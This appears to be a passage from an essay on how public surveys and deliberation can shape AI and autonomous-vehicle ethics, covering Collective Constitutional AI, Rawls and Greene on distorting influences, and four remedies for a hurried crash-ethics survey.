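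*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, produced a public alternative in 2023. They recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not match race with the recruiting company's tools, and they screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. The invitation was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

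Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The researchers provided the first 21 statements, including "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on up to 30 statements before adding any. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant proposals, 275 statements remained.

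The selection method was meant to protect minorities. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. Each statement then received a score for group-aware consensus:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

Suppose group A makes up 80 per cent of participants and group B the rest. If 95 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B agree with a statement, 90 per cent of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports scores 0.74 and ranks higher, despite less support overall. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution.

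To make the two models comparable, the researchers took the top public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They did not base this cut-off on any view about how much agreement a principle needs.

The score also does not protect against a bias that both groups share, because such a bias creates no disagreement between them for the method to detect. If 83 per cent of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.69 and misses the cut-off. If the wording or a recent news story raises support by five percentage points in both groups, the statement scores 0.77 and is included.

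Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The constitutions overlapped by about half, and the public one placed more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility to disabled people. They measured social bias with a test that describes an ambiguous situation and checks whether the model uses a stereotype to resolve it. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

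This result is encouraging because it shows that public input need not make a model more prejudiced, but it does not prove that voting on principles reduces bias in general. The researchers trained only one model for each constitution, so they could not tell how much the scores vary from one training run to the next. They also had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution.

More surprisingly, the model trained on the public's principles matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model, by two to three percentage points for groups across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the principles on impartiality. People asked what principles a machine should follow may not want it to reproduce their own views, and a designer who fits a model to their individual judgements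 would miss that preference.

Votes on principles show little about how people would make trade-offs. A participant can support both free speech and protection from offensive content without deciding which should take priority when they conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve such conflicts. The Moral Machine does record trade-offs, because visitors have to give something up in every crash scenario. Nobody has tested whether hurry and mood affect votes on principles the way they affect choices between victims, although people who have to get through 30 statements may well rush.

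In *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, OpenAI reported asking more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and comparing their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it intends. The participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on, so the public's role was mainly advisory.

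### When an influence is a distortion

Rawls gave the most influential account of which moral judgements deserve trust. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he required judges to have nothing to gain or fear from their verdict, to inquire carefully into the facts and to give every side a fair hearing. They should also feel certain of the verdict, and other competent judges should tend to reach the same one at other times. His shorter version in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) excludes judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain.

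These conditions rule out hurried answers and answers given from the passenger's point of view. But requiring certainty is awkward for machine ethics, because a strict filter would also remove most judgements about close cases, such as the kidney pairs on which Boerstler and colleagues' participants wavered, and keep mainly those that nobody disputes.

Good conditions don't guarantee good judgements either. A slave owner could have defended slavery calmly and confidently after long reflection. Rawls's remedy was reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their judgements about cases with general principles and revise whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. Richard Brandt objected that making beliefs fit together doesn't make them credible if they weren't already, since a racist's beliefs can be coherent. Defenders such as Norman Daniels answer that the process should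 also include scientific knowledge and rival moral theories. The racist would then have to defend false claims about other people, though he might still not give them up.

Survey designers can judge an influence by whether it gives respondents a reason that bears on the choice. Learning that a patient's cancer is unlikely to return gives them a reason to change their minds about who gets a kidney. Time pressure and incidental emotion, such as amusement from a comedy clip, give them no such reason, so by this test they distort answers even if respondents never notice their effect. The test is harder to apply to a feature of the dilemma itself, like physical contact with the victim, because people disagree about whether it is a reason.

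### Greene, Berker and the moral premise

Greene argues that psychology can discredit some moral intuitions. In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), he and his colleagues varied the way in which the man on the footbridge dies. About 31 per cent of people approved of pushing him by hand, while 63 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a remote switch. Greene's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

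1. The intuition against pushing the man responds to the use of personal force.
2. Whether a killing involves personal force is morally irrelevant.
3. So the intuition is a poor guide to whether pushing him is wrong.

In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), the philosopher Selim Berker examined an earlier version of the argument, in which the irrelevant features were those that made a dilemma personal. He argued that all the moral support for the conclusion comes from the second premise, because no brain scan can show that a feature is irrelevant. People who already believe a feature is irrelevant can reach the conclusion by noticing that judgements vary with it, without knowing which part of the brain is active. The scans give no one else a reason to accept it. Berker also pointed out that utilitarian judgements may have the opposite fault of ignoring features that do matter.

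In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene accepted that the argument needs a moral premise, but replied that it can be a premise nearly everyone holds. If a study found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants of one race for the same crimes, nobody would need convincing that race is irrelevant to what sentence a defendant should get. The finding would still matter, because the judges might not have known that race affected their sentencing.

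Both points are sound, and for a survey designer they are compatible. A randomised survey can establish the first premise more cheaply than a scanner can, and the designer can put the second to respondents by showing them the gap between pushing and the trapdoor and asking whether the method should matter. But even if everyone says it should not, people who approve of the trapdoor and disapprove of pushing must then change one of the two judgements, and the irrelevance of personal force doesn't determine which. They could decide that pushing is acceptable, or that using the trapdoor is also wrong and only felt less like killing. Greene needs a further argument to favour the first option.

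There is also a positive case for trusting emotion. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), the philosopher Peter Railton argues that feelings are partly learned and can reflect experience that people cannot put into words. Outside the dilemma, a person who pushes strangers off bridges is normally dangerous, and a plan to stop a trolley with a human body would normally fail. Reluctance to push may therefore be sound guidance, even though the dilemma stipulates that the plan will work.

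The patients with ventromedial damage give this case some support. They have lost much of their empathy and guilt, so they should be unusually good judges if emotion only interferes with moral judgement. Yet few people would want to base a machine's moral code on these patients' judgements, and Rawls's requirement of sympathetic knowledge would probably exclude them. Emotion can also lead people to favour the larger group, as it did when Liu and colleagues showed participants pictures of people in pain.

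Greene accepts that emotions are often reliable. He compares them to a camera's automatic settings, which work well for familiar scenes, and reasoning to the manual mode, which is better for new ones. Since nobody has much experience of programming cars for fatal crashes, he would presumably trust intuition less there. But asking people to reason more would probably make little difference, because Rehren's meta-analysis found that encouraging reflection hardly changes the average judgement.

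Designers should not discard answers merely because emotion influenced them. They have good reason to remove the effect of feelings unrelated to the case, but feelings about the victims should count unless the respondents themselves reject the influence of those feelings when they learn of it.

### Four remedies for one hurried survey

Suppose a manufacturer gives 1,000 people five seconds to decide, as observers, whether a car should kill a pedestrian or its two passengers, an adult and a child. In this example, 34 per cent choose the pedestrian's death, the same share as among the hurried observers in Frank and colleagues' fourth study, so the car's rule is to spare the pedestrian. When observers in that study had 30 seconds, 57.4 per cent chose the pedestrian's death. The manufacturer now suspects that hurry distorted its result and has four ways to respond.

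**Asking again under better conditions.** If the manufacturer repeats the survey with 30 seconds and people answer as they did in the study, the majority switches and the car kills the pedestrian. The code loses little legitimacy this way, because it still consists of answers people gave. But as Frank and colleagues noted, whoever sets the time limit could choose it to get a particular result, so the manufacturer should publish the conditions before anyone answers. It should also explain why 30 seconds is enough, since Rawls's careful inquiry would probably take longer.

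Longer surveys can add their own bias, because busy or impatient people are more likely to drop out. Patil and colleagues' results suggest that more reflective people tend to be more utilitarian. If those who stay are unusually reflective, the second survey's results might favour the two passengers partly because different people finished it.

**Correcting the answers statistically.** The manufacturer could instead keep the hurried answers and adjust them for the estimated effect of hurry. In *Computational ethics*, Awad and colleagues favour something similar for kidney allocation. A system would learn from people's choices how much weight they give each factor, and its designers would then adjust those weights using experiments on what unbiased participants would choose. The aim is a code that follows what the public would believe without ignorance, inattention, confusion or "excessive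 emotion". Deciding how much emotion is excessive is itself a moral judgement.

The results depend heavily on the source of the correction. Adding the 23.4-point difference from Frank and colleagues' fourth study brings the figure to 57.4 per cent, so the car kills the pedestrian. But because the study's groups were small, the correction has a margin of error of about 19 points, and the true figure could be anywhere from 38 to 77 per cent. A bigger trial would narrow this range, but it would also make the correction unnecessary, because the manufacturer could use the answers of the trial's unhurried group instead.

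A statistical correction is therefore most useful for crashes that no unhurried person has judged, but its estimate then has to come from a different crash. If the manufacturer used the 6.7-point difference between the observers in Frank and colleagues' second study, the corrected figure would be 40.7 per cent and the car would spare the pedestrian. The 15.8-point difference from the third study would give 49.8 per cent, almost a tie. All three studies asked observers about a car heading for a barrier and differed only in who was inside.

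This remedy undermines legitimacy more, because no group of respondents produced the final number and most citizens could not check it. A statistician who chooses among the three corrections effectively chooses the car's rule.

**Keeping judgements that survive reflection.** The manufacturer could show the 1,000 respondents their answers, give them the arguments on both sides and let them reconsider. In an invented outcome, 34 of the 340 people who chose the pedestrian's death change their minds, and so do 264 of the 660 who chose to spare the pedestrian. The revised answers are then

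340 − 34 + 264 = 570

votes for the pedestrian's death, a majority of 57 per cent. But if the manufacturer keeps only the answers that people did not change, 306 of the remaining 702 favour the pedestrian's death, or 44 per cent, and the car spares the pedestrian. "Surviving reflection" can mean either procedure. Counting the revised answers is more sensible, since the people who changed their minds have done exactly what the designer asked of them.

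Savulescu and colleagues' collective reflective equilibrium goes further by checking whether public attitudes are coherent with competing ethical principles. It gives those attitudes more weight where reasonable people disagree than where ethicists largely agree. This excludes ethnic favouritism but works less well for the manufacturer's crash, where saving the most lives favours the passengers and protecting people who create no risk favours the pedestrian. Because reasonable people can disagree about this case, the public's answers get more weight, and the result again depends on a survey whose findings can reverse when respondents are rushed.

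Awad and colleagues propose a computational version. Researchers write moral principles as formulas or code, measure the intuitions of representative samples of experts and the public, and compare the two on test cases. When a principle and an intuition conflict, they revise one or the other. For example, a kidney exchange might decide to favour patients in better general health, then discover in a simulation that this disadvantages poor patients, who have more illnesses. The method is good at exposing consequences that survey respondents could not have foreseen. It gives no general rule for whether to revise the principle or the intuition, so the researchers' own views may decide close cases.

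Deliberation can gain legitimacy from the reasons it produces, but few people have time for it, and a small group is less representative. It may also add pressure to conform, as a human majority did in Venerina and colleagues' experiment. Organisers can reduce this pressure by collecting final answers privately, but this does not reduce the influence of whoever selects the arguments and background facts.

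**Letting a committee decide.** On a natural reading, the German commission's Rule 9 protects the pedestrian whatever the survey found, because the pedestrian does not create the risk. It would also stop the car from giving extra weight to the child inside. The verdict is therefore the same as the hurried majority's.

A committee can reject a sincere preference that the other three remedies would keep. If unhurried, well-informed people still want a car to favour athletes over overweight people, better surveys will only measure that preference more precisely. This power to reject preferences undermines legitimacy most when the committee acts alone, because 14 appointed people can overrule millions.

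A commission's members can have biases too. Two of the German commissioners worked for carmakers and one led a motoring club, while none represented an organisation of pedestrians or cyclists. Thirteen of the 14 were men. Managers of car companies have a stake in the outcome, which Rawls's conditions would not allow. However, the commission's protection of uninvolved people gives no sign that it favoured motorists. The commission published its reasons and disagreements, and parliament could accept or reject each rule.

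The manufacturer could combine the remedies by letting a legislature decide which features a car must ignore, as Germany did, and surveying the public only about the rest. It would then report the hurried, unhurried and revised results together. If all three agreed, the time limit would hardly matter. In this crash they would differ, so regulators would at least know that the public's judgement depended on how long people had to think.
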